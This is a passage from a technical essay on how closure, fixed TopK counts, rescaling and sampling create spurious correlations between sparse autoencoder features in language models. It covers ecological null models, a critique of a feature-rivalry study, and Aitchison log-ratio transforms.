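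However, the effect applies to every pair of tokens. Suppose that the first token in a text receives 0.84 of a head's weight and its score rises by 0.01. By the softmax rate above, every other weight falls by about 0.84%, whatever the other tokens mean. These falls do not result from any comparison between the first token and the others. To show that two tokens compete because of their content, a researcher would need to find a relation between their scores or a change in the ratio of their weights.

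RMSNorm can produce a similar effect. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found features in Gemma 2 2B whose directions have little direct influence on the next token. Removing one pair of these features from the model's vector made the model's predictions more certain, but the change was much smaller when they kept RMSNorm's divisor at its original value. This suggests that the pair acts largely through the divisor. The pair makes the vector longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks everything else in the vector, much as the large feature S shrank the shares of a and b in the earlier example. Here the division happens inside the model and changes its output.

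### When the feature extractor imposes it

Researchers choose the k in a TopK SAE, and nothing in the language model corresponds to it. The SAE activates k features on every token, though tokens may contain very different amounts of information. Bussmann and colleagues found that their BatchTopK SAE activates few features on the marker at the start of a text, where the model's vector contains little information. A TopK SAE has to activate k features there too. A correlation between features in a TopK SAE may therefore reflect the fixed k as well as the model itself.

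The experiments with SpaDE show how hard it can be to separate the two. Hindupur and colleagues wanted the features to compete, because competition lets a feature respond to a more flexibly shaped region of the vector space. They compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. Only SpaDE had no features active across different parts of speech. On a vision model, all four had features active across different image classes, but in SpaDE this was limited to certain pairs.

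These results could mean that SpaDE finds cleaner concepts, or they could reflect the choice of concepts. The concepts studied, such as the ten image classes, all exclude one another, which suits a rule that makes features compete. The paper acknowledges that overlapping concepts might produce a different pattern. SpaDE also differs from the other SAEs in measuring distances to prototypes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fixed sum.

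An extractor can make features exclude each other even without a fixed total. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. In their example, a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. The two features then look mutually exclusive, even though "short" starts with S. Absorption results from the pressure to use few features, which every SAE design applies in some form.

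Sun and colleagues found another case among features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many of these features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so that one represents the positive half of a line and the other the negative half. A vector cannot lie on both halves at once, so the two features in a pair will seldom be active together. The pattern appeared in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, so TopK's fixed limit on the number of active features cannot be its only cause, but this does not establish that two separate concepts compete.

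Comparing extractors is still useful, and Barez and colleagues recommend it, but even two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. A researcher who wants to know whether a correlation holds under a different extractor first has to match the features in the two dictionaries. A simpler check for a TopK SAE is to correlate the values before the TopK rule removes any. The encoder weights will still have adapted to the limit during training, but the limit will no longer force one feature to zero when another rises.

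### When the analyst imposes it

If an analyst divides JumpReLU activations by their total, the analyst imposes the constraint, not the model or the SAE. The resulting correlations depend on which features the analyst included in the total, as the correlation between a and b did in the earlier example. The model would have computed the same thing if the analyst had chosen different features.

This is the easiest case to correct because the raw activations still exist. The analyst can correlate them directly or recompute the shares with a different set of features and see whether the result changes.

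### Two hard cases

Features for the days of the week may exclude one another for a reason that involves none of the three. A token can name Monday or Tuesday, but rarely both. Suppose an SAE has one perfectly accurate feature for each day. On tokens that name a day, exactly one of the seven features is active, so their on/off values sum to one. If the days are equally common, the correlation between any two features on these tokens is −1/6. The text imposes this constraint, so it would appear with any accurate extractor. It also depends on the unit of text. A timetable may name all seven days, so features that exclude each other on tokens can occur together in documents.

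Real weekday features may be less tidy. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days as a circle in a two-dimensional space. If the days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, and a feature that points towards Monday has a value on Tuesday that is 0.62 times its value on Monday. With a JumpReLU threshold at half the Monday value, the feature is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, but with a threshold at 0.7 times the Monday value, it is active only on Monday. Features for neighbouring days would therefore co-activate in the first SAE and exclude each other in the second, although the model and the text are the same. Even when a constraint comes from the text, then, how it appears in the measured features depends on the extractor's settings. These figures are derived from the geometry, not measured on a trained SAE.

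An SAE trained on rescaled inputs is harder to classify. Gao and colleagues subtract the average entry from each of the model's vectors and rescale the result to a length of one before passing it to the SAE. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, do much the same with SAEs for models that control robots. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead assume a dataset scaled so that its average squared value is one, which still allows individual token vectors to differ in length.

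Rescaling each vector separately constrains the values of its features. If a vector has two perpendicular features with values of 3 and 4, its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 changes the values to 0.6 and 0.8. If the first value doubles to 6, the rescaled values become 0.83 and 0.55. The second rescaled value falls by 31% even though its original value is still 4. When the features are perpendicular, the squares of their rescaled values sum to one, or to a different constant after RMSNorm. A real dictionary has far more features than the vector has entries, so the feature directions overlap and the constraint is only approximate.

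The rescaling affects the strength of features more than their presence. Mai and colleagues divide all the feature values by the same positive number and add no constants afterward, so the order of the values stays the same. For a given set of encoder weights, the same k features are therefore selected with or without the division. Their on/off counts do not change, but the correlations between their activations can.

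Rescaling the extractor's input imposes this constraint, but GPT-2, one of the models that Gao and colleagues studied, does almost the same thing to its own vectors. Before each layer component reads the vector, the model subtracts the average entry and divides by the standard deviation, which fixes the length up to a constant factor. The rescaled values are therefore the better guide to what the next component receives, and for that question the competition between features is part of the model's computation. They are misleading about what earlier layers have written into the vector, because the model also passes the vector on without rescaling it. The same SAE can therefore give a genuine correlation for one claim and a spurious one for another. An analyst who stores each vector's original length can multiply the activations by it and compare the two sets of values.

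### The case for normalizing

Raw activations can also be spuriously correlated. If some tokens have larger vectors than others for reasons unrelated to their content, all features will tend to be stronger on those tokens. Suppose each raw activation is the product of the feature's own level and a magnitude that all features share. If the levels are independent, and the levels and the magnitude each have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, any two raw activations have a correlation of 0.25/0.5625 = 0.44. Yule had already described this reverse of Pearson's problem.

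Dividing by the total removes the shared magnitude exactly, because that magnitude multiplies both the total and each feature. However, closure creates a negative correlation. With ten features whose levels follow the same distribution, this correlation is −0.11, as calculated earlier. That is a quarter of the size of the correlation that the division removed, and it shrinks as the number of features grows. Normalizing is clearly the better choice under these assumptions, but it is a poor one with only two features, or if one feature accounts for most of the variation in the total.

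Differences in the number of active features per token can have a similar effect on co-activation. Suppose an SAE activates 10 features on half of all tokens and 80 on the rest, a range that Bussmann and colleagues' results make plausible. If each feature's chance of being active is small and proportional to the number active on that token, and features are otherwise independent, the lift of every pair is the average of the squared numbers divided by the square of their average, or 3,250/2,025 ≈ 1.6. Every pair would be active together about 60% more often than expected by chance, simply because some tokens activate more features than others.

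Comparing only tokens that have the same total or the same number of active features removes the differences between tokens, but it also holds the total constant within each group, so the closure identity applies there too. A better correction uses a measure of magnitude that does not depend on the features being compared. Without such a measure, shuffling the features within each group while preserving the total gives a null model for the remaining correlations.

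The best divisor also depends on how the magnitude affects the model's computation. If a layer applies RMSNorm before using the vector, most differences in overall length never reach that layer, so an analyst studying its input has good reason to remove them. The appropriate divisor is then the root mean square that the model uses. Dividing by the sum of a chosen set of SAE features would make their activations add up to one, but the model never performs that division.

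## Co-activation counts in sparse autoencoders

Co-activation counts ignore how strongly a feature fires, so the sum of the activations doesn't affect them, but the number of features active on each token does. A TopK SAE keeps that number constant, which makes unrelated features fire together slightly less often than independent features would. In most other SAEs the number varies, which makes unrelated features fire together more often than independent features would, usually by a larger margin.

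### A fixed number of slots

Take a dictionary of 16,384 features with k = 32, and suppose that every feature has the same chance of being among the 32 largest on any token. Exactly 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of features then fire together on each token. If each feature fired independently at the same rate, which is about 0.2% of tokens, the average would be 512 pairs. The fixed count removes 3% of the co-activations, so every pair has a lift of about 0.97. For n features,

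lift = (1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/n)

φ = −1/(n − 1)

The formula for phi is the closure identity applied to on/off values that sum to k. The deficit in lift arises because a feature that takes one of the 32 slots leaves 31 for the others. The deficit is therefore about 1/k in any large dictionary, or 3% for k = 32 and 0.7% for k = 150.

Phi is only −0.00006 here, but features this rare cannot have a phi below about −0.002, so the value is 3% of the way from zero to its minimum. Phi and lift thus measure the same shortfall on different scales. Normalized PMI is −0.0025, far too close to zero to affect a search for values above 0.6.

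The deficit is nearly impossible to detect in a single pair, because at these frequencies a 3% deficit reaches two standard errors only after about 1.1 billion tokens. An average over all pairs shows it immediately, because exactly 496 pairs co-activate on every token, with no sampling error. Finding that the average pair of TopK features co-activates 3% less than expected therefore only recovers the value of k.

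The effect is larger on narrow data. Suppose an analyst studies answers to one kind of question, and the same 30 features are active on every token. If four other features compete for the last two slots with equal chances, each fires on half of the tokens, and a given pair fires together on one token in six instead of the one in four expected under independence. The lift is 0.67 and phi is −1/3. In a milder case, 12 features are always active and 200 compete for the other 20 slots, which gives a lift of 0.95 and a phi of −0.005. The effect depends on the number of open slots and the number of features competing for them, not on the size of the dictionary.

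No published study appears to have measured how much correlation a fixed count creates in a trained SAE, and the figures above are derived from the TopK rule alone. A simple experiment would compute co-activation from the same encoder twice, once with the TopK rule and once with a separate threshold for each feature, set so that the feature fires equally often in both cases.

The limit on active features explains very little of the baseline in Levinson's ordinary SAE, which had a mean absolute phi of 0.00227 over 35 million tokens. With 20,480 features, a strict limit of 64 active per token would contribute about −0.00005 per pair, or 2% of that in magnitude. Sampling noise would contribute about 0.00013 if tokens were independent. Levinson also replaced the batch rule with a threshold for each feature before counting, so whether a feature fires does not depend on the other tokens in the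 batch.

In the same study, Levinson trained four more ordinary SAEs, whose mean absolute phi was about 0.00215, with a spread of only 0.00001. Levinson argues from this small spread that the 7.5% reduction from the modified training method is not noise. But the four runs lie well below the baseline of 0.00227. The modified SAE's value of 0.0021 is only about 2% below their average, though this comparison may not be fair if those runs differed in some other way.

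### A number that varies

If the number of active features varies between tokens, the bias is positive, as in the earlier example of an SAE with 10 or 80 active features per token. If 20 features are active on half of the tokens and 120 on the other half, unrelated features have a lift of about 1.5.

A single formula covers both this case and the fixed count. If the number of active features has mean m and variance s², and the dictionary is large, unrelated and equally frequent features have

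lift ≈ 1 + (s² − m) / m²

With a fixed count, the variance s² is zero and the lift is 1 − 1/m, where m is the mean count. The lift is 1 when the variance equals the mean, as it nearly does when many rare features fire independently. A larger variance raises the lift above 1. With a mean of 64, a standard deviation of 8 gives a lift of 1, and a standard deviation of 32 gives a lift of 1.23.

In Levinson's dictionary, a lift of 1.23 would correspond to a phi of 0.0007, about a third of the measured baseline. This assumes that the number of active features varied that much in this SAE, which BatchTopK permits. Variation in the count could therefore explain much more of the baseline than the limit on the average, which explains almost none of it.

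Counting co-activation by document makes this bias stronger because long documents contain more features. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and half of the documents have 200 tokens and half have 2,000. Each feature appears in 18% of the short documents and 86% of the long ones. Across all documents, the pair has a lift of 1.43, a phi of 0.47 and a normalized PMI of 0.38. For features that fire on 0.01% of tokens, normalized PMI falls to 0.12. A normalized PMI cut-off of 0.6 would exclude both pairs, but at 0.3 the first would be counted as a discovery.

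### How negative phi can be

Two features cannot fire together less often than never. If they fire on fractions p and q of the tokens, and p + q is at most 1, setting the joint rate to zero gives the lowest possible phi:

φ_min = −√( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) )

*Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) gives equivalent bounds for yes/no labels in general. The formula gives the earlier figure of about −0.01 for two features that each fire 1% of the time. The minimum phi is −0.11 at 10% and reaches −1 only at 50%. A search for pairs with a phi below −0.1 will therefore find no pairs of rare features, even if many such pairs never fire together.

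The upper limit of phi depends on how different the two frequencies are. Suppose one feature fires on 10% of tokens and a second fires on 0.1%, but only on tokens where the first is also active. An analyst would expect this pattern from a general concept and a specific one, such as "animal" and "poodle". Phi is only 0.095, even though the relation has no exceptions.

*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes from these limits that phi is not a particularly useful measure for yes/no events. This criticism is fair when an analyst judges a single pair, because 0.095 looks weak and −0.01 looks negligible. The limits matter less when an analyst compares pairs with similar frequencies. Dividing phi by its minimum is a simple correction for negative values. The result equals one minus the lift, so an analyst looking for features that exclude each other can report the lift directly.

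### How many tokens a zero requires

If two features never co-activate in a sample, the sample may simply be too small. Independent features with frequencies p and q should fire together on about Npq of N tokens. *Characterization and reduction of variability in selection based on effect-size* (2016), which studies diseases that occur in the same patients, shows that such joint counts follow a Poisson distribution around the expected number. The probability of zero joint tokens is then e^(−Npq), which falls to 5% when Npq is 3. An analyst therefore needs about 3/(pq) tokens before a zero is evidence of anything:

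| Frequency of each feature | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.2% | 750,000 |
| 0.01% | 300 million |

This rule applies to one pair chosen in advance. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so a 5% chance of a false zero for each pair would produce an expected 6.7 million false zeros. To expect fewer than one across all pairs, an analyst needs about 19/(pq) tokens, or 190,000 for features that each fire on 1% of tokens. This estimate is optimistic because neighbouring tokens share a topic and carry less information than independent ones.

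Small samples also create false positives. If two features each appear in 2 of 5,000 documents and share one, their lift is 1,250 and their normalized PMI is 0.84, although the evidence is a single document. The study of diseases found that lift tends to be higher for pairs with low expected counts, and that phi has the opposite bias. The top pairs by lift will therefore include many rare features, while the top pairs by phi will favour common ones. Analysts usually respond by requiring a minimum frequency. This removes the coincidences, but the minimum has to be much higher for studying exclusion than co-activation. In 5,000 documents, two equally frequent features must each appear in at least 122 before a count of zero shared documents passes the 5% test.

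### Null models from ecology

Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about tables of the same form, with species in place of features and islands in place of tokens. In 1975, Jared Diamond described pairs of bird species near New Guinea that never shared an island, and explained many such patterns by competition. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that chance would also produce such pairs, because some species live on few islands and some islands hold few species. They compared real tables with random ones that had the same number of islands for each species and the same number of species for each island.

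An analyst can build the same null model for features by repeated swaps. The analyst looks for two tokens and two features such that feature A fires only on the first token and feature B only on the second, and then exchanges them:

| | Before: A | Before: B | After: A | After: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | on | off | off | on |
| Token 2 | off | on | on | off |

Each token still has the same number of active features, and each feature still fires equally often. After enough swaps, only the relations that these totals impose remain. Shuffling each feature separately across tokens, which suffices for the closure effects in shares, preserves only the frequencies and gives the wrong baseline here:

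| Case, with unrelated features | True lift | Baseline from separate shuffling | Baseline from swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 32, all slots open | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Four features competing for two slots | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 20 or 120 active features | 1.50 | 1 | 1.50 |

For a TopK SAE, the analyst can preserve the TopK rule instead of the totals by shuffling each feature's values from before the TopK step and then applying TopK again. This simulates the competition for slots directly, but it can change how often each feature fires, so the analyst has to check the frequencies afterwards.

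A baseline of random pairs takes less compute. Li and colleagues compared the phi of features that point in similar directions with the phi of randomly drawn pairs. Any bias that affects all pairs equally appears in both groups. However, the features in the random pairs need frequencies similar to those in the other group, because the bounds on phi would otherwise differ between the groups.

One objection ecologists raised to fixed totals also applies to SAEs. Competition may reduce the number of species on an island, so holding that number fixed in a null model can hide some of the competition the model is meant to detect. This matters little for a TopK SAE, because a researcher chose the number of active features, k. It matters more for a JumpReLU SAE, where the number varies by token. If one feature really suppressed hundreds of others, the tokens where it fires would have fewer active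 features, and a null model that kept those lower totals would hide part of the suppression.

The other objection is that two species may never meet because one lives in forests and the other in marshes, even if they don't compete. Features for French and German text likewise rarely fire on the same token, because most passages are in one language. The swap test would correctly reject independence for this pair, but that does not show that either feature suppresses the other. An analyst can narrow the possible explanations by swapping only within documents of the same language or topic.

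### How current studies count

Few studies of SAE co-activation use a null model that preserves the number of active features, but several are designed so that this number isn't fixed. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) mapped the concepts in a biology textbook with Gemma Scope SAEs. It compared each feature's highest activation on any token in a sentence with a threshold calibrated to that feature's own distribution. Features in a sentence were not ranked against one another, so a strong activation in one did not keep another from being counted as active.

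The number of active features can still vary, and it rises with the length of the text. Winnicki and colleagues count a feature as present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any of its sentences, and they link features by Jaccard similarity. For two independent features that are each present in a fraction p of the units, the expected Jaccard similarity is p/(2 − p). If p is 5% for sentences, the result is 0.03. For paragraphs of five sentences it is 0.13, and for chapters of 200 sentences it is nearly 1. These figures assume that a feature's presence in one sentence is independent of its presence in the others, which exaggerates the increase, but similarities at different scales still need different baselines.

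The graph keeps the strongest links of each feature, so it would contain links even if all the features were unrelated. The main evidence that it is meaningful is that features from the same chapter of the textbook lie close together, although the layout did not use chapter labels. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the step that selected features for the graph favoured those concentrated in particular chapters or sections.

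Jiang and colleagues chose normalized PMI over a simpler measure, the larger of the two conditional probabilities, because many more pairs scored high on the simpler measure. It does not correct for how common each feature is. They also found pairs that co-occur in documents mostly because both features fire on the same token or on adjacent ones. Often the two features represent the same concept, but poor labels hide this. The researchers excluded these pairs from their analysis of real data.

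As a check, they drew 100 random pairs of sufficiently frequent features, wrote new labels for the features, and had a language model judge which documents contained each concept. Based on these judgements, most random pairs had a low normalized PMI, while the pairs selected by the SAE generally scored higher. This makes it unlikely that the selected correlations come from the SAE alone. The check does not remove the effect of document length, because the judge reads the same long and short documents.

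An SAE's design can affect co-activation in ways other than fixing the number of active features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on the image model CLIP. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, weighting each case by the specific feature's activation. The resulting graph had about 2,120 features for the TopK SAE and was empty for a matching-pursuit SAE, although both SAEs had 64 active features per image and about 6,100 features in total.

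Grandien and colleagues tentatively attribute the empty graph to the way matching pursuit selects features. It chooses one feature, subtracts that feature's contribution from the model's vector, and chooses the next feature to match what remains of the vector. Suppose the vector equals the direction of feature A, and feature B has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A. An encoder that computes all features at once using these directions gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.8, so both can be active. Matching pursuit chooses A, nothing remains, and B gets zero. Similar features therefore exclude each other, and these are the features most likely to represent a concept and its special cases.

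The result also holds beyond CLIP, though not perfectly, since the matching-pursuit SAE produced one group on Gemma-4. Both designs had the same number of active features, so that number cannot explain the difference between 2,120 features and none. Chance is also unlikely to produce links in this graph. Unrelated features would reach a conditional probability of 90% only if the general feature were active on about 90% of all images, and a later step removes features with too many links.

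Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, come closer to showing the effect of the count itself. They studied an extractor that activates small groups of directions, called blocks, and keeps the four strongest blocks on each sample. Their artificial data contained four concepts per sample. When the extractor split one concept between two blocks, using both would have reconstructed that concept best, but would have left no block for one of the other concepts. The two blocks fired together more often than expected by chance, but still not very often.

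With k = 4 and 256 blocks, unrelated and equally frequent blocks would have a lift of 0.75, so a comparison with a lift of 1 understates how strongly two halves of one concept are linked. The limit on slots is a plausible explanation for the infrequent co-firing, but the study did not test it by varying k.

In the same experiments, methods that group features by their firing did worse when concepts were correlated. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained an ordinary SAE, grouped its features in two ways, and measured how much of each true concept's variation the best group explained. When concepts were independent, the figures for the two methods were 60% and 65%. They fell to 41% and 59% when concepts tended to occur together, probably because the methods merged features of different concepts that often fire together.

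### When the count is too low

The limit on active features can also change what the features represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* using artificial data with known true features. Five features each fired 40% of the time, so two were active on average. An SAE with an average of 2 active features recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active features.

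In this second SAE, the learned directions deviated from the true ones according to how the features were correlated. One of the five features was positively correlated with the other four, and the SAE added some of that feature's direction to each of theirs. When the correlation was negative, the SAE subtracted some of it instead. This can partly compensate when an SAE has to omit a feature, because the features that remain active help predict the missing one.

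A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. Training therefore rewards the wrong features, and every feature in this SAE was affected. With a limit of 18, which is too high, some features were also wrong, but many were correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on indirect evidence for language models, whose true features are unknown. They measured how strongly SAE directions overlap with typical model vectors. This overlap should be low if each direction represents one concept. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the average number of active features fell below about 200. SAEs with an average near 200 also did best at predicting known concepts from a few features. Many public SAEs average fewer than 100 active features.

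This is a more serious problem for co-activation than the deficit in lift. A null model can correct the counts for a fixed k, but it doesn't correct the features themselves. If a feature for French poetry contains a negative component of Harry Potter, as in the paper's example, a correlation between the two features partly reflects how the SAE saved slots. Increasing k reduces both problems, and at k = 200 the deficit in lift is only 0.5%. The best check is to train SAEs with several values of k and see whether a relation persists.

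### The Feature Rivalry study

Some researchers read negative correlations between features as evidence of competition inside the model. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether features compete more strongly when a language model is uncertain. The study used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The model generated 20 answers to each question. Questions counted as ambiguous if the first words of their answers varied a lot, and as unambiguous if they varied little. Each group had 200 questions.

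At each of 13 layers, Harshavardhan recorded the SAE activations on the last token of every question. Harshavardhan then kept features with an average activation above 0.01, sampled 300 of them and computed the Pearson correlation of all 44,850 pairs across the 200 questions. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry. Ambiguous questions had significantly more negative correlations at layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵).

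A fixed number of active features cannot explain the negative correlations, because the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, not TopK. The plain ReLU in the paper's description would not hold that number fixed either. Sampling error is a bigger concern. With 200 questions, the correlation between two independent features has a standard deviation of about 1/√199 = 0.07. By a normal approximation, 5% of such correlations fall below −1.645 × 0.07, or about −0.12, so unrelated features would have a rivalry score near −0.12. The study reports no such baseline, so a negative score is not by itself evidence of rivalry.

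The normal approximation is rough for features that are usually zero. If two unrelated on/off features are each active on 10 of 200 questions, there is a 59% chance that they are never active on the same question. Their phi is then −0.053, the lowest possible value. The 5th percentile for such pairs is also −0.053, compared with −0.12 for features active on half of the questions. The score therefore becomes more negative when the selected features are active more often, even if none of them compete.

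Comparing two groups of questions solves part of the problem. Both groups contain 200 questions from PopQA, and the study sampled the same number of features for each. Sampling error that is equal in both groups cancels out, but other differences between the groups remain. Ambiguous questions might activate the selected features more often or cover a wider range of subjects. If they cover a wider range, features for authors and features for capital cities would exclude each other, because a question is usually about one or the other. Using the same dataset for both groups doesn't guarantee the same mix of subjects.

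The p-values are also far too small. The study's Mann-Whitney test treats the 44,850 correlations in each group as independent observations, but they come from only 300 features and 200 questions, and each feature appears in 299 pairs. With this many observations, even tiny differences are significant. The p-value at layer 0 implies that a randomly chosen correlation from the ambiguous group is lower than one from the unambiguous group about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At layer 12 the figure is about 51%. A valid test would randomly reassign questions to the two groups many times and recompute the difference in scores each time, so the observations would be the 400 questions instead of tens of thousands of pairs.

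The result at layer 0 is also hard to interpret. Harshavardhan describes this layer as coming before any attention or feed-forward processing. If that is right, the vector on the last token depends only on that token, so any difference between the groups would have to come from which tokens end the questions. If the activations were instead recorded after the first layer's processing, the vector could reflect the rest of the question, but the result would no longer show that uncertainty is present from the start.

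Harshavardhan also tested 20 strongly negative pairs at layer 10 by adding the difference between the two features' directions to the model's vector on 50 ambiguous questions. At the lowest strength, this changed 20% of the answers on average, compared with 14% for a random direction, and it had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 pairs. This is reasonable evidence that the directions affect the output, but weak evidence of rivalry, because the difference between two active but unrelated features might also have more effect than a random direction. Pairs of active but unrelated features would have been a more informative control.

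In a final experiment, a rivalry score for individual questions predicted whether the model answered correctly. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, was 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability the model gave to its top token. The rivalry score measures how far the directions of the 50 most active features on a question point away from one another, without using correlations. It may be a useful signal of uncertainty, but it doesn't measure whether those features suppress each other, and it would be the same if their activations across questions were unrelated.

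## What log-ratios recover and what they do not

A null model estimates how much of a correlation comes from a constraint. In 1982 Aitchison proposed instead replacing shares with quantities that closure cannot change. The simplest is the ratio of two features, since dividing both by the same total does not change it. The logarithms of such ratios reliably measure relative change, but they do not recover the correlation between raw activations.

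### Two requirements

Aitchison's approach is based on two requirements. Scale invariance means that multiplying every feature on a token by the same positive number must not change the result. Subcompositional coherence means that conclusions about some features must not change when the analyst drops the others and divides the rest by their new total. *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis* explains coherence with two scientists, one who has the full composition and one who has only some of its parts. They should reach the same conclusions about the parts they both have.

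The correlation of shares is scale invariant but not coherent. In the earlier example with features a, b and S, dropping S changed the correlation between the shares of a and b from +0.88 to −1. The correlation of raw activations is coherent but not scale invariant, since dropping S does not change it but multiplying all the features on some tokens by ten does.

Log-ratios are scale-invariant, so an analyst who applies them to SAE features has to be willing to ignore the overall size of the activations, even though that size affects the decoder's output.

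### The three transforms

The log-ratio of two features is log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = log xᵢ − log xⱼ. D features have D(D−1)/2 log-ratios, but D−1 of them determine the rest. For example, log(x₁/x₃) is the sum of log(x₁/x₂) and log(x₂/x₃). Three standard transforms summarize the log-ratios in different ways.

The additive log-ratio divides every feature by one reference feature, here the last:

alr(x)ᵢ = log(xᵢ / x_D), for i = 1, …, D−1

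The centered log-ratio divides every feature by the geometric mean of all of them, g(x) = (x₁x₂…x_D)^(1/D):

clr(x)ᵢ = log(xᵢ / g(x)) = log xᵢ − (1/D) Σ log xⱼ

The D centered values always sum to zero. The isometric log-ratio removes this redundancy by using D−1 perpendicular coordinates:

ilr(x) = Vᵀ log x

Each column of the matrix V has length one, sums to zero and is perpendicular to the other columns. For three features, one choice of V gives the coordinates (log x₁ − log x₂)/√2 and (log x₁ + log x₂ − 2 log x₃)/√6.

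Token C in the first section had raw activations of (2, 3, 15) and shares of (0.10, 0.15, 0.75). Both versions give the same results, because the total cancels:

| Transform | Values for token C |
|---|---|
| Additive, with the third feature as reference | −2.01, −1.61 |
| Centered | −0.81, −0.40, 1.21 |
| Isometric | −0.29, −1.48 |

An isometric transform preserves distances. Token A, with raw activations of (2, 3, 5), differs from token C only in its third feature. The distance between the two tokens is 0.90 in centered coordinates and in any isometric coordinates. In additive coordinates, the distance depends on the reference feature. It is 1.55 with the third feature as reference and 1.10 with the first.

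An analyst who uses isometric coordinates has to choose V, usually by splitting the features into two groups, then splitting each group again, and so on. For ten features, Greenacre and colleagues count more than 34 million ways to do this. The choice changes what each coordinate means but does not affect distances. In *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted which of five body sites a bacterial sample came from. One standard classifier was 97.1% accurate with either of two kinds of isometric coordinates. When the splits were partly random, the ten most important coordinates had an average overlap of 0.01 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With coordinates based on a fixed tree of bacterial groups, the overlap was 0.65. SAE dictionaries have no agreed tree, so an important isometric coordinate may reflect the analyst's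 grouping more than the model.

### Softmax outputs and their scores

For softmax, log-ratios are easy to interpret. Each output is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials, so log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Z. Subtracting the same expression for output j cancels log Z:

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

The average of log p over all outputs is z̄ − log Z, where z̄ is the average score. Subtracting this average from log pᵢ cancels log Z again:

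clr(p)ᵢ = zᵢ − z̄

The log-ratio of two outputs is thus the difference between their scores, or logits, and the centered log-ratio is the score minus the average score. The scores 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 from the earlier example average 0.73. Their centered values are 0.47, 0.17 and −0.63, which are also the centered log-ratios of the softmax weights 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Yamada and colleagues prove this identity for classifiers, and Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, derives it for attention. In an attention head, the average covers only the tokens the head can read, so it changes as the text gets longer.

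When attention or a router uses softmax, the log-ratio of two weights equals the difference between their scores before softmax. Applying log-ratios therefore amounts to using those scores, which a researcher with access to the model can record directly. If a router keeps only a few experts and renormalizes their weights, the equality still holds for any two kept experts. It fails for sparsemax, where a third score can change the ratio of two weights.

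Correlations between the scores can still mislead. Adding the same number to all of a head's scores changes none of its weights, so the scores contain a common level that does not affect the output. Lee points out that a query vector (the vector a head compares with each token) can raise or lower this level through its length. Suppose that the scores of two tokens vary independently with a variance of 1, and that a common level with a variance of 9 is added to both. The scores then correlate at 0.9, although the attention weights are unchanged. Differences between scores avoid this problem because the common level cancels.

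Log-ratios also depend on how sharply a head focuses. Papamichalis and Ruane show that dividing all the scores by a temperature τ divides every log-ratio by τ and its variance by τ². Halving the temperature therefore quadruples every log-ratio variance without changing the order of the weights, so a difference in log-ratio variance between two heads may reflect only a difference in sharpness.

### The worked example in log-ratios

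For the features a, b and S, the results are as follows:

| Statistic for a and b | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of raw activations | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of shares | +0.88 | −1 |
| Correlation of centered log-ratios | +0.74 | −1 |
| Variance of log(a/b) | 0.082 | 0.082 |

The variance of log(a/b) is the same for raw activations and for shares, with or without S. The standard deviation is 0.29, so the ratio a/b typically varies by a factor of e^0.29, or about 1.3.

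The centered log-ratios of a and b correlate strongly, although the features are independent. The variance of log a is 0.041, that of log b is the same, and that of log S is 1.207. Since clr(a) = (2 log a − log b − log S)/3, and clr(b) has the same form,

cov(clr(a), clr(b)) = (1.207 − 4 × 0.041)/9 = 0.116

var(clr(a)) = (1.207 + 5 × 0.041)/9 = 0.157

and the correlation is 0.116/0.157 = 0.74. Nearly all of it comes from S, which is part of the geometric mean and therefore lowers both centered values when it rises. The centered values sum to zero, so the closure identity applies to them just as it does to shares. The centered log-ratios of a and S correlate at −0.93. An analyst who drew a network from these correlations would again conclude that S suppresses two features that support each other.

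Additive log-ratios do no better at avoiding spurious correlations. With S as the reference, log(a/S) and log(b/S) correlate at +0.97, which is Pearson's common divisor effect on a logarithmic scale.

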